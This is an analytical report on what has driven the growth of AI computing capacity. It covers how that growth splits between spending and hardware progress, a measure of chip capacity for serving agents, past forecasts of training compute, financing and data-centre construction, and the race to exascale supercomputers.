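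This split is only arithmetic and doesn't show what would have happened without better chips. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for better computers, which make AI systems more capable, which attracts users and more investment. If chips had stopped improving in 2019, large models would have cost much more, and companies might not have multiplied their budgets as they did. If so, some of the 70 per cent is an indirect result of better hardware. Higher spending could also lead to better hardware, since it pays for chip designers' research.

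### Counting chips or counting dollars

Pilz and colleagues also split the same growth into the number of chips and the speed of each chip. Each year, the leading machines had 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. By this method, half the growth seems to come from better technology, compared with 30 per cent in the calculation by cost. The table adds a third split, by electricity.

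| Unit | Yearly growth in units | Yearly growth in FLOP/s per unit | Share of growth from more units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 50% |
| Dollars of hardware | 1.9 times | 1.3 times | 70% |
| Watts of power | 2.0 times | 1.3 times | 70% |

The calculations differ because what counts as a "chip" has changed. If total cost grew 1.9 times a year and the number of chips grew 1.6 times, the hardware cost per chip rose by a factor of 1.9/1.6, or 19 per cent a year. Buyers therefore paid for part of each new chip's extra speed. A Blackwell chip, for example, consists of two large pieces of silicon in one package. If Nvidia sold them separately, the same data centre would have twice as many chips, each half as fast.

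Over a longer period, the price difference is much larger. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, at about 5.5 times the price in constant dollars. Counting chips means attributing the whole 200-fold increase to hardware progress, but performance per dollar rose about 37-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the higher price accounts for nearly a third of the growth in performance per chip.

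Pilz and colleagues describe two machines that show the same thing. Summit, the leading AI supercomputer at the start of 2019, had 27,648 chips and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025, cost an estimated $7 billion, and was more than 50 times as fast. If it was exactly 50 times as fast, each of its chips was about seven times as fast as one of Summit's. But the hardware cost per chip, including servers and networks, rose from about $7,200 to $35,000, so a dollar bought only 1.4 times as much speed. On a logarithmic scale, the larger number of chips accounts for half of the growth in speed. Higher spending, which covers both the additional chips and the higher cost per chip, accounts for 91 per cent.

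The 91 per cent is probably too high, since Summit belonged to a government laboratory that may have paid less than a company would. A trend based on two machines is also less reliable than one based on 57. Summit was unusually large for its time, so the world's leading machine grew only about 1.9 times a year between Summit and Colossus, compared with 2.5 times for the whole group.

The calculation in dollars is the right one for seeing how much more capacity a fixed budget can buy. The number of chips is more useful for planning a network or anticipating failures, because each chip is another part that has to be connected and can break.

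### AI chips sold each quarter

The same method works for the whole market. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49, the yearly growth in price-performance, implies that spending grew about 1.7-fold a year, which would account for 56 per cent of the increase. But the two rates cover different periods. The 1.49 is for 2023 to 2025, including the flat stretch, while the 2.5 is for 2024 to part of the way through 2026.

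Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly spending on each type of chip make it possible to compare like with like. Multiplying the spending by the price-performance of each chip, and adding up the results, gives these growth factors:

| Period | Computing power sold | Spending | Price-performance | Share from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.98 | 102% |
| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2024 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 71% |
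| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 43% |
| Whole period | 40 | 16 | 2.5 | 75% |

In 2023, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion to $15.5 billion. The average dollar bought slightly less computing at the end of the year than at the start, so higher spending accounted for more than 100 per cent of the growth in computing bought. In 2025, improvements in computing per dollar accounted for more than half of the growth. Over the whole period, higher spending accounted for three-quarters of a fortyfold increase.

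The 43 per cent figure for 2025 shows that higher spending isn't always the main cause of growth. It is partly due to Blackwell chips replacing the H100 throughout that year. A similar change may not happen every year, and without one, either total growth will slow or spending will have to rise faster.

A single developer can grow faster than the market by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data centres' electrical power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year. The additional electrical power accounts for 79 per cent of that growth, and more efficient hardware for the rest. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold a year for Anthropic.

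Sales in a quarter or a year add to the world's stock of chips, so the two can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so the chips added that year had twice the computing power of all the earlier ones. They also had 2.7 times the computing power of the chips added in 2024. Epoch AI reports that the stock has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. The 2.5, 2.7, 3.0 and 3.3 are therefore compatible, but an analyst who divides one of them by a price-performance figure needs to match both the period and the quantity.

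### Frontier training runs

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that training costs are growing 3.5 times a year. If both rates describe the same models and years, then

share of growth from spending = ln 3.5 / ln 5 ≈ 78 per cent

and developers get about 1.43 times as many FLOP per dollar each year. At the ends of the interval for training compute, the share is 90 or 70 per cent.

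Spending accounts for a smaller share of the growth in training compute under older estimates. Pilz and colleagues cite compute growth of 4.2 times a year from 2018 to 2024, and Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 to 2023. Together, these figures imply that spending accounts for 61 per cent of the growth. Combining the 2.4 with the newer compute estimate of 5 would give 54 per cent, but the periods are too different for that figure to mean much.

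Training compute has two other sources of growth that don't require a larger computer. One is time, since the longest runs became 1.4 times longer each year between 2019 and 2025. The other is lower precision. Measured in 16-bit arithmetic, the fastest company machines improved 2.7 times a year. Measured in whichever format each machine handled fastest, from 32-bit to 8-bit, they improved 3.0 times a year, or 1.11 times more. Multiplying these factors gives the growth in training compute that Pilz and colleagues cite:

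2.7 × 1.11 × 1.4 ≈ 4.2

Measured in logarithms, faster machines at a constant precision account for 69 per cent of the growth, longer runs for 23 per cent and lower precision for 7 per cent. The figure for lower precision assumes that all developers used the fastest format their chips offered, but some did not.

Longer runs make it harder to separate the effects of spending and hardware. A developer who uses the same cluster for 1.4 times as long does 1.4 times as much computation. The developer buys no more chips, so the acquisition cost doesn't change, but the amortised cost rises with the time. Splitting growth by amortised cost therefore counts a longer run as higher spending.

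Longer training runs help explain why the cost of a run has grown faster than the cost of the machines. If machine costs grow 1.9 times a year and run length grows 1.4 times a year, the amortised cost should grow about 2.7 times a year, somewhat more than the 2.4 times that Cottier and colleagues found. Pilz and colleagues also mention the rising cost of research staff, but the 2.4 figure covers only hardware and electricity.

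Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic gives a developer more FLOP at no extra cost, which counts as better price-performance. But the model may not benefit as much from each 8-bit operation as from a 16-bit one, so the calculation can overstate the gain. These figures also exclude algorithmic efficiency, the improvements that let developers reach the same result with fewer operations.

### Measuring capacity for AI agents

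An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program, in many steps. Inference means running a trained model. The model produces its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's parameters and the cache, which stores results from earlier in the task. If memory can't supply this data quickly enough, the chips' arithmetic units have to wait.

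Memory size also limits how many agents a computer can serve at once. As an invented example, suppose a server has 1,000 gigabytes of memory, the model's parameters take up 800, and each agent's cache needs 10. The remaining 200 gigabytes are enough for 20 agents. A server with 2,000 gigabytes has room for 120 agents, six times as many, even if its chips do no more operations per second. Storing the parameters in half as many bits would give the first server room for 60 agents.

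*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI uses to measure capacity for agents. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at the same time in a standard agent task. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the task as a request with 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache, to which the chip must add about 1,000 new tokens. The chip must therefore keep a lot of earlier text available while doing relatively little new work on each request. Communication between chips and support for short number formats also affect a chip's score.

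In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Li reported that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold (90 per cent interval 4.2 to 5.1). On a logarithmic scale, a 2.6-fold increase in peak 8-bit computing power accounts for 63 per cent of this growth. The other 37 per cent came from chips that could serve more agents per unit of peak speed.

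Most of that improvement came from Blackwell chips. By mid-2026 they made up half of the world's peak AI computing power but about 73 per cent of its capacity for agents, so per unit of peak computing power they could serve about 2.7 times as many agents as other chips did on average. A GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 on the index, although its advantage in peak 8-bit speed is much smaller. Even if a GB300 cost twice as much as an H200, a dollar spent on GB300s would buy four times as much capacity for agents.

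FLOP/s can understate progress on tasks that depend on memory and communication when designers improve those faster than arithmetic, as they have more recently. In earlier years it was more likely to overstate progress on these tasks, because memory was improving more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that computing performance doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity took about 4 years to double and memory speed took 4.1.

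The index is an imperfect measure of progress because its result depends on the chosen task, much as a consumer price index depends on the goods in its basket. A chatbot that answers short questions needs much less cache than an agent, so extra memory would help it less. Training needs a different balance of arithmetic, memory and communication, so a chip's score for serving agents is a poor guide to how quickly it could train a model.

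The scores are also calculated rather than measured. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. This wouldn't affect the growth rate if every chip fell short by the same proportion, but older chips may fall short by less because programmers have had longer to tune software for them. If an H200 reached 80 per cent of its predicted capacity and a GB300 only 50, the GB300's advantage would be fivefold instead of eightfold. Better software could later raise the GB300's real capacity without new hardware.

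AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, avoids some of this uncertainty by running agents on actual machines. According to the company's *All articles*, the test replays the work of real coding agents, finds the largest number of agents a system can serve while meeting set response speeds, and divides that number by the electricity the system uses. The result is useful to an operator whose power supply limits the number of machines, but it doesn't show how many agents a dollar of hardware can serve. Separating progress from spending would also require the price of each system.

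Epoch AI expects growth in capacity for agents to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much of this capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the total had grown to 4.6 times its level a year earlier. If the total was 1 unit in mid-2025, it was 4.6 units a year later, so buyers had added 3.6 units. If they add 3.3 times as much in the following year, or about 11.9 units, the total will reach 16.5 units, which is 3.6 times its mid-2026 level. The next improvement in chips also looks smaller. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's VR200, from the generation after Blackwell, can serve about 2.2 times as many agents as a GB300.

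## How far spending can carry growth in compute

Most of the recent growth in computing capacity has come from higher spending, but no budget can keep growing several-fold a year. Since 2018, researchers have tried to estimate how long spending can keep growing this fast, and whether compute growth that depends on it is a good reason to expect much more capable AI systems.

### The 2018 trend

The debate began with OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). Its main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from a 2012 image-recognition network to a 2017 system that taught itself the board game Go. Over that period, the training compute of the largest runs rose more than 300,000-fold. OpenAI originally put the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts, and later corrected it to 3.4. Either figure means roughly tenfold growth a year. If training compute had doubled every two years, as Moore's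 law would suggest, it would have grown only sevenfold over the same period.

OpenAI counted a system's training operations from its design where it could. Otherwise it estimated them from the chips and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, which trained on two graphics cards for five to six days, the two methods gave 4.7 × 10^17 and 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

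OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most of the results in the chart needed eight GPUs or fewer. The largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI therefore thought the trend could continue for several more years, and it recommended preparing for "systems far outside today's capabilities".

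### When the budgets would run out

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, accepted the trend and asked who could pay for it. Training compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years, while the price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run was therefore growing by

1/0.97 − 1/12 ≈ 0.95 tenfold steps a year, or 1/0.97 − 1/4 ≈ 0.78

which means a tenfold rise every 1.05 to 1.28 years. (Carey gives 1.1 to 1.4 because his footnotes confuse years per tenfold step with steps per year, but this moves his dates by half a year at most.)

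Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including experiments. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one project, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. He assumed a limit of $200 billion for the US government, or 1 per cent of GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project had reached. At the trend's pace, companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. New kinds of chip that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add only another 3 to 4 years. Carey concluded that the trend had to end within 3.5 to 10 years, between early 2022 and mid-2028, and might well end sooner.

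The argument doesn't depend much on his guesses about budgets. When costs grow tenfold in little more than a year, a budget limit ten times higher extends the growth by only that long.

### Garfinkel's argument

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Ben Garfinkel argued in 2019 that OpenAI's figures could justify expecting very capable AI later, although many people took them as a sign that it would arrive sooner.

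People already knew what the AI systems of the time could do, so OpenAI's analysis changed only their estimate of how much compute had gone into them. If the same results had taken more compute than people believed, each doubling of compute had achieved less. Suppose that AI improved by 100 points on some scale between 2012 and 2017. Someone who thought compute had grown sevenfold, or 2.8 doublings, would attribute about 36 points to each doubling. If compute had grown 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings, each doubling would account for only about 5.5 points.

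Garfinkel next assumed that faster growth is harder to sustain, for the reasons Carey gave, and that compute was one of the main drivers of progress, as OpenAI supposed. On these assumptions, progress should slow fairly soon, and AI will have advanced less by then than people had expected. He noted that observers of other fields treat it as bad news when spending rises exponentially but progress doesn't speed up, as has happened in drug discovery.

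The lower return per doubling doesn't change the forecast as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate. Another 18 doublings in five years would still add 100 points. The forecasts differ once growth slows. If compute doubled only every two years, five years would add 14 points at the lower return and 89 at the higher one.

### Replies to Garfinkel

The forum post *On AI and Compute*, also from 2019, treats capability as the product of compute and the quality of the algorithms. If compute is higher than people thought, then either the algorithms are worse than they thought or capability is higher. Garfinkel's first premise takes capability as known, but nobody had a good scale for comparing a Go program with a person or an animal. The post concedes that the natural response is still to lower the estimate of the algorithms' quality. A commenter on the post added that forecasters who had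 extrapolated from visible progress, without knowing how fast compute was growing, should now expect human-level AI later. This seems right, and it limits Garfinkel's conclusion to those forecasters.

Another reply is that AI may reach some required level of compute before growth stops. If an ability needs a certain amount of training compute, faster growth brings it closer, even if earlier increases achieved little. Carey's example was the computation needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. The median of some widely differing estimates for this was about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Garfinkel had anticipated this argument. It requires an independent estimate of the level, reasons to think that growth will last until AI reaches it, and reasons to think that the compute would be nearly sufficient by itself. He doubted that anyone could make a compelling case for all three.

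Training with 10^25 FLOP also gives the same result whether the developer got the compute from cheaper chips or a larger budget, if the data and methods are the same. Carey's finding that spending drove the trend is therefore a reason to expect the trend to end, but not to think that the compute already bought was less useful.

Cheaper chips give every researcher more compute, whereas higher spending gives more only to the projects that can afford it. Garfinkel pointed out that if progress depends on the computing power available to a typical talented researcher, a trend among the richest projects is weak evidence about future progress.

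### What happened to the trend

AlphaGo Zero used about 10^23 FLOP in October 2017. If training compute had kept growing tenfold a year, the largest run would have reached about 10^31 FLOP by mid-2025. The largest published estimate for a model by then was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 20,000 times less. Training compute had grown about threefold a year on average since AlphaGo Zero.

Growth in compute fell below the trend soon after OpenAI described it. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, reports that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero used, whereas the trend implied several hundred times as much. Companies can't have reached the limit of what they could spend, since training a large model in 2020 cost millions of dollars and Carey put that limit at $20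 billion. AlphaGo Zero may have used an unusually large amount of compute for its time, in which case the underlying trend was never quite so steep.

Fast growth then resumed. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, or fivefold a year. Carey's limits now look low for total spending. Amazon alone expects to invest $220 billion in 2026, more than his limit for the US government, although this pays for buildings and equipment with many uses over many years. His limits for a single project are still untested, because even the largest training runs probably cost a few billion dollars at most.

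AI systems also continued to improve. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a capability index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The best score among other models rose by only 6 points a year. Compute growth well below the 2018 trend was therefore enough for rapid progress, which a reader of Garfinkel might not have expected. This doesn't refute his point about returns, because the recent acceleration came with a new method, and the index doesn't measure progress between 2012 and 2017.

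### CSET's projection

In 2022 CSET extended the trend of training compute doubling every 3.4 months and compared the cost of the largest model with US GDP. If the price of computing stayed the same, the largest model would cost as much as US GDP in June 2026. If computing per dollar doubled every four years, this would happen in November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. The first two dates have passed, and no known training run has cost even a thousandth of US GDP.

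CSET also asked when the trend would run out of chips. It estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year and that each lasted three years. It then assumed that every chip could do 1.63 × 10^14 useful operations per second. On these figures, by December 2025 the trend would require a single model to use every such chip in the world for three years:

3 × 35 million × 1.63 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 3 years ≈ 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP

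CSET's estimate of the number of chips was much too high because it applied the data-centre share of Nvidia's revenue to the number of GPUs Nvidia sold. Data-centre chips cost far more than those in home computers, so their share of units is smaller than their share of revenue. Epoch AI estimates that even in 2024 the manufacturer TSMC made only 1 to 2 million H100s. But chips became much faster than CSET assumed. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the total is about half of CSET's, and the trend would have reached this lower limit about four months before it reached CSET's.

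CSET's arithmetic was therefore robust, but its starting assumption was already out of date. CSET itself noted that recent models had fallen below the trend and that growth would probably slow rather than end abruptly.

CSET wrongly expected progress to rely much more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. It estimated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 GPUs for a year, or about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and cost over $2 billion, which it considered a very high price but possible for a nation-state. A private company, xAI, had 100,000 H100s at one site by September 2024, and the largest training run of 2025 used slightly more compute than CSET's example. Training compute grew more slowly than in the 2018 trend but still reached that size within about three and a half years of the estimate.

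### Paying for the next machines

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720 to $740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), up from about $640 billion in their January plans. Wall Street analysts raised their forecasts even more, from an average of roughly $485 billion for AI investment in January to $730 billion in July, according to figures compiled by Reuters (The Next Web, 2026). Microsoft has since cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

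Together, these companies can no longer pay for all their investment with the cash from their operations. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that investment by the same four companies and Oracle was growing about 70 per cent a year, while their cash from operations was growing about 23 per cent. It projected that investment would exceed that cash around the third quarter. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) found that the five spent $230.4 billion in their most recent quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, and that only Microsoft's operations generated enough to cover its spending.

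Bank of America estimates that the companies' investment could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The companies can borrow the difference. They issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to the same article.

AI developers have much smaller incomes than these companies, so borrowing is harder for them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained the use of equipment and buildings that cost far more than its annualised revenue, which was less than $9 billion in November 2025. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the loans, and the lenders can claim the chips if it stops paying.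 For the buildings, other investors lent $15.2 billion to companies that are constructing five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment.

Suppliers made this borrowing cheaper by taking on some of the risk. Broadcom will cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip loans, and Google supports the leases on the buildings. Of the chip loans, $24 billion have Broadcom's backing and carry 5.75 per cent interest, while the $4.5 billion without it carry 8.5 per cent. On $24 billion, the difference would come to $660 million a year, though part of it arises because the lenders without that backing are also repaid last.

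Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The best evidence for this is the $4.5 billion lent without Broadcom's guarantee, because those lenders relied on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips. But that was only 13 per cent of the chip loans. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic's payments, the value of the chips and Broadcom's sales could all fall together, so Broadcom would owe the most under its guarantee when its own sales were down.

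The Information reports the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a cost approaching $7 trillion. Both views may be right for different periods, since lenders who can supply tens of billions of dollars for one developer today may not be willing to supply trillions for the industry by 2030.

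### Construction and power

Larger sums take longer to turn into computing capacity. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large enough order requires new buildings, power plants or chip factories (fabs). In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the delays as follows.

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
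| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time a project takes. This slows growth if investors wait to see what one generation of AI models earns before they pay for the next. If they increase their investment tenfold each time, and successive steps take one, two and three years, growth falls from tenfold a year to 3.2-fold and then 2.2-fold. Epoch AI estimated that this effect would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

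Spending has not slowed so far. The 2025 estimate assumed OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Investors evidently paid for more compute before seeing complete results. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from cloud companies, some of which began building before it signed a contract. Such companies can shorten one customer's wait, but someone still has to build the sites.

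Construction times vary widely. xAI finished the first stage of its original Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI found that sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power. Anthropic's five debt-financed sites belong to several developers, who can build at the same time and already had land, permits and power connections.

The record for computing power at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, took the record with 300,000 in June 2025 and had 690,000 by March 2026. Colossus 2 now leads with 1.5 million. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028, which is less than the roughly 6 million the record would reach by then if it kept doubling every seven months.

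Ranking data centers by electrical power gives a different order. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle first in November, with 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. About one in five of these data center estimates may be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

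The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That would be a doubling in about sixteen months rather than ten. Companies may still announce larger sites, but a gigawatt site usually takes about two years to build, so few are likely to be finished by mid-2028.

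### Longer runs and larger shares

The compute of one training run can be written as

training compute = world capacity × share used × utilisation × seconds

If world computing capacity triples each year, as it did in 2025, and training compute grows fivefold, the length of a training run multiplied by its share of world capacity must grow by a factor of 5/3, or about 1.67, a year. If runs became 1.4 times longer each year, as they did until 2025, their share would have to grow by 19 per cent a year. Neither length nor share can grow indefinitely, because a developer eventually has to release the model and a share can't exceed 100 per cent.

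Longer runs have a cost that is easy to miss. Suppose a developer wants to finish as much computation as possible by a fixed date, using machines that it can't replace during the run. If the capacity available to it grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L does an amount of computation proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

Starting a training run earlier gives it more time but smaller machines. Its total compute is largest when its length L is 1/g, where g is the continuous growth rate of available capacity. If capacity doubles every seven months, g is 1.19 a year and the best length is about ten months. If better methods also made each operation three times as useful every year, the best length would fall to about five months. Lengthening runs from today's two to four months to ten months could increase their compute at most fivefold, and probably less.

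The share of world capacity that a single run uses has more room to grow. The example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, on 100,000 H100s for 145 days, would have used very roughly 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2025. A run is easiest at a single site, so the table shows how much computing the largest site could do in 145 days, at the same speed per chip, and compares it with a trend that starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 and grows fivefold a year.

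| Start of run | Largest site, H100-equivalents | Maximum in 145 days, FLOP | Trend when the run ends, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 200,000 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |
| November 2026 | 1.5 million | 7.5 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^27 |
| January 2028 | 3.7 million | 1.9 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^28 |

In early 2025 a developer could have kept up with the trend using half of the largest site. Now it would need all of Colossus 2, and in 2028 nearly three sites the size of Hyperion. It could close part of the gap by using 8-bit arithmetic, running for longer or connecting several sites. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI has limited data on frontier models after early 2025 and the trend may already have changed.

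The same limit applies to a developer's total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI capacity, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent. If the two have 20 per cent and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 per cent within five. For training runs, Epoch AI suggested in 2025 that developers could keep up fivefold growth for another year or two by moving computing power from other work to training. That would leave less for experiments and serving users.

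### Continued growth or a slowdown

The strongest evidence for continued growth in compute is AI developers' revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing equipment by 2028. United Daily News (2026) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to invest considerably more in 2027 than in 2026. These plans can change, but many of the sites for the next year or two are already under construction.

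Investors are less confident. In a November Bank of America survey, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a cut in investment within six months, according to PYMNTS. Only 16 per cent wanted companies in general to invest more. Oracle expects its investment to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029.

Growth in compute becomes much harder to sustain once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. If price-performance improves by 49 per cent a year, buyers would have to spend 4/1.49, or about 2.7, times as much each year to quadruple the computing power they buy annually. AI investment may be $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1 per cent of world output. Growing 2.7-fold a year from there, it would exceed $7 trillion in 2029 and $50 trillion in 2031, about half of current world output. Epoch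 AI argues that such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically.

Fivefold annual growth in training compute therefore looks possible for another year or so, unlikely through 2028 and very hard to sustain into the 2030s. Growth could slow gradually, since constant spending would still buy more capacity every year. If buyers had kept spending at its 2025 level and retired no chips while price-performance improved by 49 per cent a year, the world's stock of computing capacity would have doubled in the first year, then grown by 74 per cent in the second and 64 per cent in the third.

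## Supercomputer speed records and the exascale milestone

AI companies have increased their computing capacity mainly by spending more, and a supercomputer operator can break a speed record in the same way. The argument that speed records don't measure technological progress has three premises:

1. A computer's speed is the number of its units (chips, for example) multiplied by the useful speed of each unit.
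2. The buyer's budget sets the number of units.
3. A larger budget is not better technology.

A record may therefore show only that someone had more money.

An exascale computer does at least 10^18 operations per second (one exaflop/s) in 64-bit arithmetic, which operators usually demonstrate with the HPL test. In May 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first machine on the TOP500 list to reach that speed. American planners had been working towards exascale for more than a decade.

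### Making Frontier work as one machine

Setting a supercomputer speed record takes more than buying enough chips, because all the parts have to work together. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier* describes how difficult this was. Frontier has about 60 million parts, and one failure could stop the whole machine. The last cabinet arrived in October 2021, but the machine kept crashing for months, even though its parts worked individually.

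By 13 May 2022, the deadline for the next TOP500 list, Frontier's best result was 614 petaflop/s. That beat every other machine on the list but was barely half the promised speed. Engineers then noticed that the machine's power use spiked and dropped every four minutes. This happened only when all the servers ran together, so it had not shown up in tests of single servers. On 27 May Frontier reached 1.1 exaflop/s.

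The engineers had made the machine 1.8 times as fast in two weeks without making it any larger. The multiplication is still correct, because the gain appears as a higher useful speed per unit. But a buyer can't look up useful speed before placing an order, because it depends on the network, the software and the engineers as well as the chip.

Once engineers have solved these problems, making a machine larger reduces its energy efficiency much less. KAIROS, a small French supercomputer, and JUPITER Booster in Germany use the same type of Nvidia chip, server design and type of network, but JUPITER is 328 times as fast on HPL. According to TOP500, KAIROS achieves 73.3 gigaflop/s per watt, and JUPITER's speed and power work out to 63.3, which is 14 per cent less. The first machine of a new size is therefore better evidence of progress in coordination than later machines of the same size.

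### Folding@home's exaflop

Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, announced in March 2020 that it had passed an exaflop, more than two years before Frontier did. So many people had joined to help study the coronavirus that the project estimated their computers' combined speed at more than 10^18 operations per second. The volunteers had bought these computers for other purposes, so no single budget determined how many there were.

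Folding@home estimated its aggregate capacity, mostly in 32-bit arithmetic, from the number and type of computers taking part. Frontier's operators measured a single system's performance on one problem in 64-bit arithmetic.

Home computers would do very badly on Frontier's test. Suppose that 200,000 of them, with a combined speed of one exaflop/s, tried to solve the 8,294,400 equations that the supercomputer Tuolumne solved for its HPL score. The arithmetic would take about six minutes. But if P machines share n equations in the usual way, each must receive about

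n² / √P ≈ 1.5 × 10^11 numbers

from the others. At 8 bytes per number, that is 1.2 terabytes for every home, which would take 27 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second. The combined speed would fall to about 4 petaflop/s, or 0.4 per cent of an exaflop/s, even if signals took no time to travel.

Slow connections hardly affect Folding@home's work, which splits into independent parts. The project could therefore run a huge number of simulations at once, but it couldn't run any one of them anywhere near an exaflop/s. A scientist who wanted a single, very detailed climate simulation would have needed a machine like Frontier.

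### Whether money could have bought an exaflop sooner

In 2007 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, asked a group of experts whether engineers could build an exascale computer by 2015. In *The Tops in Flops* (2011), the group's leader, the computer scientist Peter Kogge, described the simplest way to do it. Blue Waters, a supercomputer then under construction in Illinois, would deliver 10 petaflop/s on 15 megawatts, so a hundred copies would reach an exaflop/s on 1.5 gigawatts. Kogge called this absurd because it would need a good-sized nuclear power plant next door.

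*Frontier* (2023), a conference paper on the machine's design, says one definition of a supercomputer at the time was whatever $100 million could buy. The US Department of Energy (DOE) estimated that a megawatt of power cost about $1 million a year. At these prices, a hundred copies would have cost roughly $10 billion to buy and $1.5 billion a year to power.

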